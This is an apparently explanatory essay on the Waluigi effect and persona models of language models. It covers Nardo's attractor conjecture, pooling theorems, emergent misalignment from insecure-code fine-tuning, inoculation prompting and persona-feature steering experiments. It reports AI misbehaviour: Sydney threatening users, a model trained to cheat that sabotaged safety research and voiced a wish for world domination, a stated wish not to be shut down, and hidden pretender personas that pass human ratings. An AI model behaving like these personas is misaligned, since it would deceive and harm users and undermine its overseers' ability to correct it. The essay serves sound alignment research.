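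In the version of the author mixture that separates the writer from the voice, the arrival of a hero like Roger makes it more likely that the writer will soon use the voice of a villain like Cruella, but it doesn't make the hero's own lines more likely to become villainous. In a chat, the formatting marks whose turn it is, and the model writes only the assistant's turns. If the model expects an antagonist, the user is an obvious candidate. The argument for opposite personas applies better to a model writing a whole story with several characters.

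The villain can take over the assistant's own lines only if the model predicts a plot twist in which a character who seemed good turns out to be bad. Several commenters agreed that such twists are more common than the reverse. Others gave examples of villains who become heroes, such as Gru in *Despicable Me* and the title character of *Megamind*. In reply to a similar point, Nardo said that a good character who has been posing as a villain is still a practised deceiver, so his return to acting good would not give developers what they wanted.

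The Waluigi effect matters more the more often a model treats conversations as fiction. One commenter argued that a model imitates authors before it imitates characters, and that authors are less likely than their characters to reveal themselves as villains. Another predicted that as the training text came to include more transcripts of helpful assistants, models would learn to treat them as a separate kind of document that doesn't follow the conventions of plot.

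The pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues support that prediction. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs sharply lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices. If training on good characters reliably produced their opposites, the rate should have fallen less or even risen.

### The attractor conjecture and Sydney

Nardo also made a stronger conjecture, which the post calls tentative. It says that hidden bad personas are attractors, states that a conversation tends to fall into and then stay in. Applied to Bob, the reasoning goes as follows:

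- At first the model gives some weight to a sincere Bob and some to a pretending Bob.
- A pretending Bob may at any moment do something that a sincere Bob never would, such as declare his love of croissants. If he does, the sincere Bob's weight drops to almost zero and stays there.
- A sincere Bob never does anything that would rule out the pretending Bob, because the pretending Bob is imitating him.
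- So the longer the conversation lasts, the more certain it is that the pretending Bob will take over.

The asymmetry in the middle two steps is real, and Nardo connects it with the KL divergence, which also depends on direction. Suppose the pretender gives himself away in 5% of his turns. Each good turn by Bob then favours the sincere Bob by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 0.07 bits of evidence, while a single turn in which he gives himself away is decisive for the pretender.

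Nardo's evidence came from the Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which had threatened its users. Nardo looked at a list of its bad conversations, including one that began with a user asking when the film *Avatar* was showing. The chatbot repeatedly went from polite to rude or rebellious, and Nardo never saw it change back. The conjecture would explain why the change went only one way. Rude people are sometimes polite, so a polite reply doesn't rule out a rude character, but a single rude reply rules out a character who is always polite.

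The list is weak evidence, however, because people selected these conversations for going badly, and many users probably stopped once they had something worth posting. A commenter who looked at the examples found that Bing sometimes returned to its standard apologies, and the user then had to coax it back into misbehaving. In the *Avatar* conversation, the user never tried to make it helpful again. ChatGPT was even harder to keep misbehaving, and two commenters who got a forbidden answer from it saw it revert to the usual assistant soon afterwards.

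Another commenter had a model write about VAUNT, an AI that often took over the world by force. In about half the runs, VAUNT became benevolent around the thirtieth event of the story. These trials were informal, but Lu and colleagues later measured something similar in Qwen, which drifted back towards the assistant persona after a series of ordinary requests.

Even if Sydney never recovered, its behaviour would not show that training a good trait had strengthened the opposite one. Nardo suspected that reinforcement learning from human feedback had made Sydney worse. But a commenter pointed out that, according to a popular theory at the time, Bing's chatbot had received less of that training than ChatGPT, or none.

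### Why the expected weight stays constant

Several commenters noticed that the last step of the argument for attractors is wrong. When an exact author mixture samples its own text, a persona's weight is a martingale, as the swindler's was, so on average the next turn leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the hidden bad persona has a weight of 0.1 and gives himself away in 5% of his turns, while the good persona never does anything that looks like exposure. The probability of exposure in the first turn is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If it happens, the bad persona's weight goes to 1. Otherwise it falls slightly, to 0.0955. The average of the two outcomes is

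0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.0955 = 0.1

Over n turns, the probability that he has exposed himself is 0.1 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). If he hasn't, his weight is

0.1 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.9)

| Turns so far | Probability of exposure by now | Bad persona's weight if not exposed | Risk in the next turn if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 6.2% | 0.31% |
| 50 | 9.2% | 0.85% | 0.04% |
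| 100 | 9.9% | 0.07% | 0.003% |

Each turn of good behaviour is slight evidence against a pretender. This evidence adds up over many turns, so the risk of exposure per turn shrinks and the total never exceeds the 10% we started with. The conjecture is based on a picture of constant risk. If the risk stayed at 0.5% per turn, the probability of exposure would be 22% after 50 turns and over 99% after 1,000.

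A reply in the comments, evidently by Nardo, accepts this and calls the original argument "sloppy". The constant expected weight means that a conversation's length alone can't turn a small risk into a near certainty, but it doesn't make the model safe. If one conversation in ten contains a hidden bad persona, nearly one in ten will eventually go wrong.

### Where this reply fails

The expected weight stays constant only for text that the model samples itself. A user's message can change it by any amount. Suppose the bad persona's weight is 0.85% after 50 good turns, and the user then writes something that people in the training text say to secret rebels a hundred times as often as to sincere assistants. The weight jumps to about 46%. The good turns still help, since the same message at the start would have raised the weight from 10% to 92%.

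The reply also assumes that the network updates its weights correctly. One commenter suggested that an imperfect model will track many small pieces of evidence less accurately than one large piece. A network that updated on every exposure but not on the 0.07 bits from each good turn would keep the risk at 0.5% per turn, and Nardo's conclusion would then follow. The evidence that language models violate the martingale property means such errors are possible, but it doesn't show that the errors favour bad personas.

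Limited memory has a similar effect. A model can take in only a certain amount of text, its context window, so in a long enough conversation the earliest turns drop out and the evidence of good behaviour stops accumulating. If the window in our example holds only 50 turns, the hidden persona's weight never falls below 0.85%, and the risk stays at about 0.04% per turn, or about 35% over the next 1,000 turns. With a window of 200 turns, the risk over the next 1,000 is about 0.02%. A short window therefore makes collapse likely, but the risk falls exponentially as the window grows, and current windows are many times longer than GPT-3's 2,048 tokens.

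*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, which Nardo published later in March 2023, contains a small model of this. Its vocabulary has a friendly token, an unfriendly token and a blank. The good character always writes the friendly token, while the bad one writes friendly or unfriendly tokens until an unfriendly one appears in the context window, and then only unfriendly ones. Whatever the window contains at the start, it eventually fills with unfriendly tokens.

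The same work concedes that bad personas are not the only attractors, or even the most likely ones. A model can also get stuck repeating "the dog and the dog and" forever. The work adds that a longer context window makes such states harder to leave, because all the text in the window then supports staying in them. A longer window should also make collapse into these states rarer.

One exception is a good character who becomes bad, unlike the personas discussed so far, which were bad from the start and hid it. In *Macbeth*, a loyal general becomes a murderer, and his earlier loyalty was real. In many stories, ambition, grief or bad company corrupts a good character, and a model that imitates such stories faithfully has to reproduce that change.

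Good behaviour so far is no evidence that a character won't become corrupt in this way later. Suppose a good character has a 0.1% chance of becoming corrupt in each turn and never recovers. The probability that he is corrupt after n turns is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 5% after 50 turns and 63% after 1,000. If he is still good after 1,000 turns, the risk in the next turn is still 0.1%, whereas the risk from a hidden persona would have almost vanished.

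This is consistent with the martingale property. The weight on each type of story stays constant on average, but within one type of story the character's state can move steadily in one direction. The 63% figure is based on the assumption that every conversation follows a plot in which the character is corrupted. If only a tenth do, the figure is 6%, and it can never rise above 10%.

The calculation also assumes that no one recovers. If corrupt characters have a 0.9% chance per turn of becoming good again, the share who are corrupt settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. With a recovery rate of 0.05%, it settles at 67%. So the dispute over how often fictional villains reform matters, but only for conversations that the model continues as it would a story.

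### Whether reward removes a pretender

Nardo applied the argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and training makes highly rated replies more likely. A pretender would give the replies that raters want, so Nardo argued that this training would not remove the pretender and might even make the problem worse.

The first half of this is partly right. A persona who gives himself away in 5% of his turns will receive low ratings, and training will make him less likely. But a persona who waits for an event that never occurs in training behaves exactly like a good one during training, so the ratings can't distinguish them. Ordinary prediction had the same problem with the fraudster who copied honest letters word for word. Training on good ratings can therefore leave the bad personas that hide best. One commenter noted that when a model selected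 for helpfulness does cause harm, the harm is likely to be weird.

The second half of the argument doesn't follow. Another commenter pointed out that personas who would abruptly start ranting about toaster ovens after behaving well for a long time would also get good ratings, and nobody expects training to strengthen those. If two personas always get the same ratings, the ratings can't make training favour the bad one over the good one.

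Nardo also cited experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which more of this training made some worrying statements more common, including a stated wish not to be shut down. But a commenter noted that the same experiments showed increases in agreeableness and conscientiousness, and decreases in Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Training for helpfulness should produce these changes. Most of the questions also called for a one-word answer, so the experiments don't test whether a persona changes over a long conversation.

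### A formal model with opposing personas

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive something like the Waluigi effect from different mathematics. They presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The averaging in the author mixture is what they call linear pooling. They use logarithmic pooling instead. For a possible output o, such as the next token,

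P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Here Pᵢ is the distribution of persona i, the weights βᵢ sum to 1, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the personas' probabilities rather than adding them, so a single persona with a substantial weight can make an output very unlikely by giving it almost no probability. With equal weights on the swindler and the honest writer, the request for bank details has a probability of 3%, compared with 25% under linear pooling.

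Lee and colleagues prefer logarithmic pooling partly because the last layer of a language model adds up scores that behave like logarithms of probabilities, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. They also want to treat a model as a stable coalition of personas in which every member benefits. They measure a persona's welfare by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the output that occurs. A persona benefits if its average welfare is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. They prove that a coalition in which every persona strictly benefits is impossible under linear pooling or when there are only two possible outputs. Such a coalition is possible under logarithmic pooling with three or more outputs, and if one exists, small enough changes to the model's distribution preserve it.

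The Waluigi theorem depends on keeping the change small. A developer raises the weight of a good persona, H, by an amount δ, while the model's overall output has to stay close to what it was. Write vᵢ(o) for the logarithm of the probability that persona i gives to o, minus its average under P. If the weights change by small amounts Δβᵢ, the logarithm of the model's own probability for each output changes by approximately

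ΔL(o) = Δβ₁v₁(o) + Δβ₂v₂(o) + … + Δβₙvₙ(o)

The theorem requires the typical size of this change, ‖ΔL‖, to be at most ε. Two personas are aligned if the covariance of their vᵢ under P is zero or more, and anti-aligned if it is negative. Raising H's weight shifts the output in H's direction. To keep the output nearly unchanged, the model has to offset this shift by giving more weight to a persona anti-aligned with H or less weight to one aligned with it.

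Lee and colleagues highlight a special case in which there is only one anti-aligned persona, W, and no aligned persona loses weight. Leaving out a small error term, W's weight then has to rise by at least

(δ‖v_H‖² − ε‖v_H‖) / |⟨v_W, v_H⟩|

where ‖v_H‖ is the typical size of v_H and ⟨v_W, v_H⟩ is the covariance. This is positive whenever ε is less than δ‖v_H‖.

As stated, however, this special case can't occur, because the changes in weight have to sum to zero. If H gains weight and no other aligned persona loses any, W has to lose weight. The result can hold if the weight comes from personas whose covariance with H is exactly zero, but Lee and colleagues count those personas as aligned. Suppose ‖v_H‖ is 1, W pushes half as strongly in the opposite direction, and the rest of the weight belongs to a persona that gives every output the same probability. If H gains 0.10 and the limit ε is 0.02,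 W has to gain at least 0.16, so the neutral persona loses at least 0.26.

But the weight could come from another good persona instead. If its vᵢ is the same size as H's and has a correlation of 0.98 with it, moving 0.10 of weight from that persona to H changes the output by only 0.02, which is within the limit, and W gains no weight. A model with many similar helpful personas could do this easily.

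The argument also depends heavily on the limit on the change. In the example, raising H by 0.10 would normally change the output by 0.10, five times what the limit allows. If the developer allows a change of 0.10, W doesn't have to gain any weight. Developers often penalise large changes during post-training, but they do post-training to change how the model behaves. When the limit forces W's weight up, the model's output is by assumption almost the same as before. The larger weight on the bad persona cancels the effect of the larger weight on the good one, so it doesn't make the model behave worse.

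The theorem also doesn't support the attractor conjecture. In a logarithmic pool, β is the strength of a persona's influence on every token, not the probability that this persona is speaking. The pool doesn't draw a single persona at random, so there is no hidden persona for later text to reveal.

Lee and colleagues prove a second theorem in support of a remedy, which is to bring out the bad persona deliberately and then suppress it. For the same small change to the model, this reduces the probability of a set of bad outputs by more than reinforcing the good persona alone. We can picture the change as a short step in a space with many dimensions. Reinforcing the good persona allows steps in only some directions. Bringing out the bad persona adds a direction, and if that direction is closer to the one that lowers the probability of the bad outputs fastest, a step of the same length lowers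 it more.

The results of Tice and colleagues only partly support this. Text about badly behaved AIs made the assistant less misaligned when they used it throughout pretraining, but more misaligned when they added it late. The theorem compares the best possible small steps, and it doesn't include the risk that a developer brings out a bad persona and then fails to suppress it.

Lee and colleagues support these claims with proofs rather than experiments. They call "Luigi" and "Waluigi" heuristic names for components of a probability model, which need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a network. They also prove that any distribution that gives every output some probability can be split into any number of different components. The existence of such a split is therefore no evidence that the model contains those personas. To apply the Waluigi theorem to a real model, a researcher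 would have to find the personas by some independent method, raise the weight of one, and measure what happened to the others.

### Telling an opposite from a lost persona

A model that stops behaving well may have adopted the opposite character, or it may have lost the good one and returned to the broader range of speakers its base model imitates. Harmful behaviour is a poor way to distinguish the two, because a base model already gives some harmful answers, and a user who asks for one makes it more likely, as a hidden opposite character would.

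A better test uses a harmless trait with a measurable starting point. Suppose a base model praises croissants in 60% of its replies, and training lowers this to 2%. Experimenters then give the trained model a fixed set of prompts that tend to make models drop their trained character. If the rate returns to about 60%, the model has lost the persona, but if it rises to 95%, the opposite persona has appeared. Giving the same prompts to the base model, and to a model trained on an unrelated trait, would show whether the training against croissants caused the result.

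The experimenters should also train a model to love croissants and see whether it can be made to hate them just as easily. If Nardo is right that reversing a trait takes little extra information once the trait has been specified, the effect should run in both directions. If the effect comes from stories in which apparently good people turn out to be villains, it should be much stronger for moral traits than for food preferences.

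Commenters on Nardo's post proposed parts of such a test. One suggested checking whether models trained with human feedback show more of the opposite behaviour than their base models. Another wanted Nardo to register predictions in advance and test various models blind. The same commenter warned that more capable models follow strange instructions better, so they might play bad characters more convincingly for reasons unrelated to opposites. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, can't settle the question either, because its training examples are already bad.

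When Lu and colleagues pushed models away from the assistant persona, the models took on a variety of characters rather than a single opposite, which looks more like losing a persona than reversing it. This is only indirect evidence, because they shifted the models' internal activity and did not train a good trait into a model and then try to reverse it.

One commenter tried to find a mechanism for true opposites. Suppose part of a network produces good behaviour when some internal value is positive, and that value is always positive during training. Training then never corrects what the network does when the value is negative, so its behaviour there might be reversed. The commenter found units in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that normally take only slightly negative values but that a carefully chosen prompt can make positive. The commenter also trained an agent with an extra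 input to balance a pole on a moving cart. Setting that input far from its training value made the agent incompetent. Another commenter objected that incompetence isn't the opposite of competence. An opposite agent would have used the same skill to bring the pole down.

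## How further training changes which persona the model plays

Training a language model on one reply to one prompt can change its replies to quite different prompts. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues includes a rule for predicting these side effects. Training on a reply y to a prompt x should make the assistant persona more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x.

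Suppose a developer gives the assistant instructions at the start of a conversation (a system prompt) and wants them kept secret. If a user asks to see them, the assistant could deny having any, or it could say that it can't share them. Both replies keep the instructions secret, but the denial is a lie. Marks and colleagues therefore predict that training on the denial would make the assistant more willing to lie elsewhere, and they recommend the second reply. They don't report an experiment testing this prediction.

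The rule rests on Marks and colleagues' account of training. After pretraining, the model gives some probability to many possible assistants, including rude and manipulative ones. Each post-training example raises the probability of the assistants who would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the others. The result is still a distribution over assistants, so a prompt can shift it further. For example, a long series of harmful requests in the prompt, each with a compliant answer, is overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

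Selection is meant to explain only part of post-training. For example, no persona in the pretraining text knew the format Claude uses to call outside software, so post-training has to teach it. In the persona selection model, the network learns that the assistant is someone who knows this format.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

A stronger view holds that fine-tuning is roughly conditioning and nothing more. The fine-tuned network would still be a predictor of text, with new weights on who is speaking:

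p(z | D) ∝ p(z) × p(y₁ | x₁, z) × p(y₂ | x₂, z) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, z)

Here D is the set of training pairs, from (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and z is the kind of assistant. The arithmetic is the same as for a prompt, but training on this evidence changes the network itself, so it affects every later conversation.

Suppose the model could play three kinds of assistant. A careful one has a prior weight of 99.6% and puts a hidden flaw in one program in a thousand. A saboteur, with a weight of 0.3%, puts one in 90% of programs but is otherwise harmless. A villain, with a weight of 0.1%, also puts one in 90% of programs and is harmful in everything else too. After two training examples with hidden flaws, the careful assistant's weight is about 0.03%, the saboteur's is 75% and the villain's is 25%. Thousands more such examples would hardly change the last two figures, because the saboteur and the villain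 predict the code equally well. Whether the assistant is harmful outside coding therefore depends on the prior weights rather than the training data, and in this example the model would give harmful answers to unrelated questions about a quarter of the time.

Marks and colleagues think the strong view goes somewhat too far. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's unfinished message about flipping a coin to choose the assistant's next task. Heads meant a probability puzzle about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, the base model typically gave each side about 50%. The assistant's preferences can't affect a coin flip, so if training had changed only the model's picture of the assistant, the odds should have stayed the same.

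In some studies, post-training did more than reweight what the model had already learned. One study found internal features that exist only in the post-trained model, although these were under 1% of the total. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

Bayes' rule also has no equivalent of the learning rate, the setting that determines how far each example moves the network. If a developer doubles the learning rate, the same evidence produces a different model. We can therefore use conditioning to predict which way training should push a model, but not how far.

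### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment.

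Betley and colleagues measured misalignment by having a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. They found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

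Marks and colleagues explain the result with their rule. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code for no stated reason is probably not a competent and ethical assistant. He may be malicious, enjoy subverting the people he works for, or be sarcastic. Training on such code makes the model give more weight to all these characters, who behave badly on other subjects too.

Two later experiments by Betley and colleagues fit the same pattern, though their training data contained nothing harmful. A model trained to use archaic bird names, which were used mostly by people in the 19th century, answered other questions as if it were still that century and claimed that the United States had 38 states. Another model learned to respond like the protective Terminator of the second film. When a prompt said that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like that film's murderous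 Terminator.

That second experiment resembles what Nardo predicted, since training on good behaviour made bad behaviour available. But the bad behaviour came from a particular character whose story the model already knew, and it appeared when the prompt gave the matching year. The result doesn't show that training a model to play honest or kind characters generally makes their opposites available too.

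The effect also occurs outside artificial datasets of bad answers. According to Marks and colleagues, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination.

### Whether the opposite result would have fitted equally well

A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the persona selection model could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but poorly taught, the commenter argued, so if Betley's model had stayed harmless, the explanation could have been that the training data implied a bad programmer rather than a bad person.

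Someone, evidently one of the three, replied that the training examples don't look like accidents, and estimated that about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. The commenter answered that plenty of ordinary developers do this to make error messages go away, and that malicious programmers are so rare that even suspicious code probably comes from an honest programmer.

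The argument from rarity works for one example but can fail for thousands. Suppose careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by 10,000 to 1, and that careless programmers leave a security flaw in 30% of their programs and malicious ones in 90%. Each flawed program then triples the odds that the author is malicious. After nine of them, a malicious author is about twice as likely as a careless one, and Betley's training set had 6,000. But if both groups produce these flaws equally often, more examples don't change the odds. The conclusion therefore depends on the ratio between the two groups' flaw rates, which neither side had measured.

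The reply's better point was that it is hard to argue that archaic bird names suggest a modern speaker, and the commenter conceded that this result was harder to explain away. The person who replied also said that emergent misalignment had persuaded them of the persona view, so the evidence came before the theory. The commenter wanted predictions registered before the results are known, which would be a fairer test of a rule that relies on someone's judgement about what sort of character would say a given thing.

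### Asking for the bad behaviour

As a control, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. Broad misalignment largely disappeared. The rule explains this well, because a helpful teacher would write that code too, so it is no longer evidence of a bad character.

Inoculation prompting uses this control as a training technique. The developer changes the training prompts to include a request for the unwanted behaviour and leaves the replies unchanged. In the formula for conditioning, the request raises p(y | x, z) for every assistant that follows instructions, good or bad, so the example hardly changes their relative weights. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying. They report that when Anthropic explicitly asked Claude to cheat during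 training, the cheating no longer led to a wish for world domination.

The technique doesn't teach a model to avoid the behaviour. A model that has learned to write insecure code on request will probably do so again whenever a later prompt seems to ask for it. Nadaf found that such a prompt restored a preference for misaligned answers in a model whose weights had been edited to remove it, and cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026) for the same pattern. Testing a model like this only with ordinary prompts would therefore make it look better than it is.

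The original control result also failed to replicate in one smaller experiment. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model, on Betley's two datasets and collected 400 answers from each fine-tuned model. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. If the persona explanation were right, the models trained on insecure code should have had the higher rates.

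A more sensitive measurement did find a difference. It uses a margin, M, defined for a set of questions unrelated to the training data:

M = average log p(misaligned answer) − average log p(aligned answer)

A rise in M means that the model has moved towards the misaligned answers, even if it doesn't yet produce them. Nadaf calculated the direction of the first training step on each dataset. The step on insecure code raised M more than the step on the educational version for 69% of the 75 questions, but the difference was only about 7% of their shared effect. For steps of equal size, even ordinary chat data raised M more than insecure code did. The speaker's implied intent seems to matter when the code is identical, but most of this early movement has some other cause, which Nadaf could not identify.

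### Persona features and persona vectors

If fine-tuning selects among personas the model already had, the network should contain some trace of them beforehand. Strengthening or weakening that trace should also change the model's behaviour without further training.

Researchers can look for a change of persona inside a model with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activity at one layer of a language model as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a dictionary of 100,000 or more. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Marks and colleagues report that when Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to GPT-4o, they found several features that became more active after emergent misalignment. The feature with the strongest control over the misalignment was also active on quotations from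 morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, and they called it the toxic persona feature. The model behaved worse when they added more of this feature and better when they suppressed it.

Researchers can also find a direction for a trait without such a dictionary, by comparing a model's activity in two conditions, as Lu and colleagues did for the Assistant Axis. Chen and colleagues (2025) call these directions persona vectors, and describe ones for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues emphasise that training data, instructions and examples in the prompt all move the model along the same vectors, as we would expect if fine-tuning and prompting both revise how much weight the model gives each persona. The vector for evil also breaks down into dictionary features for psychological manipulation, insults and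 conspiracy theories, which are active on pretraining text about those things.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four models with openly available weights, from 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions, and another copy on good answers from the same field. They then gave both copies the same 44 prompts. For each feature i they calculated

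Δᵢ = average activity in the harmful copy − average activity in the good copy

The subtraction removes changes that come simply from training on medicine or law. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases concerned things like the layout of a conversation, but in all four models the list also included features for sarcasm, manipulation, role play and requests to break an AI's rules. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity decreased.

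A change in activity doesn't show that a feature causes anything, so Vetter and colleagues tested 126 likely candidates by steering. This adds the feature's direction to the model's internal activity h at every token,

h ← h + α d

where d is the direction and α sets the strength. A positive α turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down. In models fine-tuned only on good answers, 25 of the 126 features produced coherent misaligned answers when turned up. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode. It raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% after the most damaging fine-tuning of the same model. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best feature reached only 16%, less than any of the harmful fine-tunes.

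Features chosen at random from the same lists almost never had this effect. Random features averaged 0.2% or less in each of three models, while the candidates averaged 2 to 5%. So reading what a feature responds to helps find the ones that matter, though most candidates still had little effect.

Steering could also reduce misalignment. Turning down a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniac declarations lowered the misalignment rate in the misaligned copies of that model to about 1% in all three fields. Turning up a Llama feature for statements about the assistant's role cut the rate in the medical copy from 23% to under 2%. However, the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to reverse it across fields. A model may have several ways of arriving at a harmful answer, so that suppressing one helps only if the model was using it.

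The harmful answers also differed in character. On the same prompt, one Gemma 2 feature produced declarations of world rule, another produced rules about how men and women should behave, and a third produced slogans for mobilising a crowd. These read like answers from different people, so a single harmful persona would not explain them all.

### Which texts activate these features

Vetter and colleagues then asked what kind of writing the features come from. They ranked one million web pages, spread evenly over 24 topics, by how strongly each page activated each of 23 features that cause misalignment. The top pages were often about dark fictional characters, or about domination and control, including first-person accounts of abuse. Many were opinion posts on political or moral subjects, or fan pages describing characters. The sarcasm features responded to mockery on any subject.

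Nobody outside the companies knows whether the four models learned from these pages, because the developers have not published their pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues used an open collection as a proxy. Both the collection and the real data draw heavily on the web, so the real data probably included similar pages. But a page can activate a feature even if it didn't help create it. For example, a feature for villains would respond to a new novel that no model had seen. Showing that such pages create the features would require training models with and without those pages, which was beyond the project's budget.

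In a cheaper experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on the pages to see whether misalignment followed. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 suitable pages each and had a language model write a user's question to precede each page. Another model removed menus and other clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

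They then had a language model use the same pages only as inspiration for new questions and answers. Training on these synthetic pairs worked much better. Gemma 3 gave 10.4% misaligned answers and just under 10% incoherent ones. Gemma 2, trained on pairs inspired by the pages for Gemma 3's feature, gave 10.8% misaligned answers. Synthetic pairs based on random web pages produced about 4% in each model at the highest learning rate, so the subject matter accounted for much, but not all, of the effect.

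The rule about characters suggests an explanation. A villain's monologue in reply to a question would be strange coming from any assistant, so it may only train the network to treat the text as a web page. An answer that recommends domination in an assistant's usual style is evidence of what the assistant is like. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that synthetic text does this efficiently.

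But the human text may have failed to cause emergent misalignment because it damaged the models' ability to answer questions at all, and an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. The experiment also changed the format and the author together. To know which of them matters, we would need people to write harmful answers in the usual question-and-answer format. According to Vetter and colleagues, all the fine-tuning datasets known to cause emergent misalignment have been synthetic, so we don't yet know whether ordinary human writing can cause it.

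### Removing the directions during fine-tuning

Steering shows that a feature can produce misalignment, but fine-tuning might normally produce it in some other way. Nadaf tested this by removing a set of persona directions during fine-tuning.

To find the directions, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write a reply under a neutral instruction. The model then read the reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the words were identical, the difference in internal activity came only from how the speaker was described. Nadaf repeated this in four fields and got a subspace for each, made up of four directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The four subspaces overlapped by 51% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for random ones.

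In a similar comparison of formal and casual styles, the subspaces overlapped even more, so overlap alone isn't unique to personas. But only about 18% of the shared persona subspace lay within the shared style subspace, which suggests that the persona subspace reflects more than tone.

During fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the model's activity every time the network ran:

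h ← h − VVᵀh

The columns of V are the directions being removed, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The term VVᵀh is the part of the activity h that lies along these directions, so subtracting it leaves no activity in them. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the persona directions reduced the rate to 0.0% on all 83 test questions. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

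The subspace partly overlaps the Assistant Axis, so removing it might have worked by changing the assistant generally. Nadaf repeated the experiment but left the overlapping part in place, and the rate was still 0.0%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector of the same size produced none.

This result doesn't show a cure, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice. Its score for giving reckless answers in the field it was trained on fell from 0.90 to 0. Before the experiment, Nadaf had set a limit of 5 percentage points for this loss. The two scores come from the same scale of alignment, so the loss isn't an independent finding, but it does mean that the intervention didn't separate the narrow lesson from its broad effects. The model may have become unable to represent a reckless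 speaker at all, which would have left it with no bad character to select or learn from.

Timing also mattered. Removing the directions from an already misaligned model while it answered eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit them out of the network's weights after training failed. Nadaf cites a 2026 experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a smaller model, in which pushing the activity away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the push. Developers therefore cannot rely on reducing a trait simply by suppressing the direction that controls it.

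Nadaf studied one model with 14 billion parameters and extracted the subspace after post-training, so "pre-existing" means only that the subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning. The persona selection model depends on the stronger claim that the subspace came from pretraining. Testing that would require the same measurement on the base model.

### Breadth without an inferred character

Several researchers explain why the effects of narrow training spread without assuming that the network infers anything about a speaker. One explanation is geometric. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can have over 30 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. If the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.2, pushing the activity one unit along the first moves it 0.2 units along the second. Training that strengthens a feature for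 insecure code will also slightly strengthen features with similar directions, some of which may be toxic. Vetter and colleagues cite Minegishi and colleagues (2026), who found that fine-tuning data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its features lie close to toxic ones.

This account explains why some narrow datasets spread more harm than others, and it provides a practical way to screen data. On its own, it does less to explain why the same code becomes harmless when the user asks for it. The account can accommodate that result, since the request changes which features are active, but it would not have led anyone to try inoculation prompting. The geometry may also have a psychological origin. If traits that go together in people become neighbouring features during pretraining, then the network makes something like an inference about character through their overlap.

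Nadaf tested a prediction on which the two accounts differ. If fine-tuning works as evidence, bad advice in four fields should cause more misalignment than the same amount in one. In the example with the saboteur and the villain, bad medical advice would rule out the saboteur. With the same total amount of text, the model trained on four fields gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, and models trained on single fields averaged 15.4%. The difference could easily be chance, and a model trained only on code and finance reached 41.0%. A measure based on the probability of misaligned answers supported the prediction, but the main comparison reversed when Nadaf also counted the probability of aligned answers, as the margin M does, so the test doesn't decide between the two accounts.

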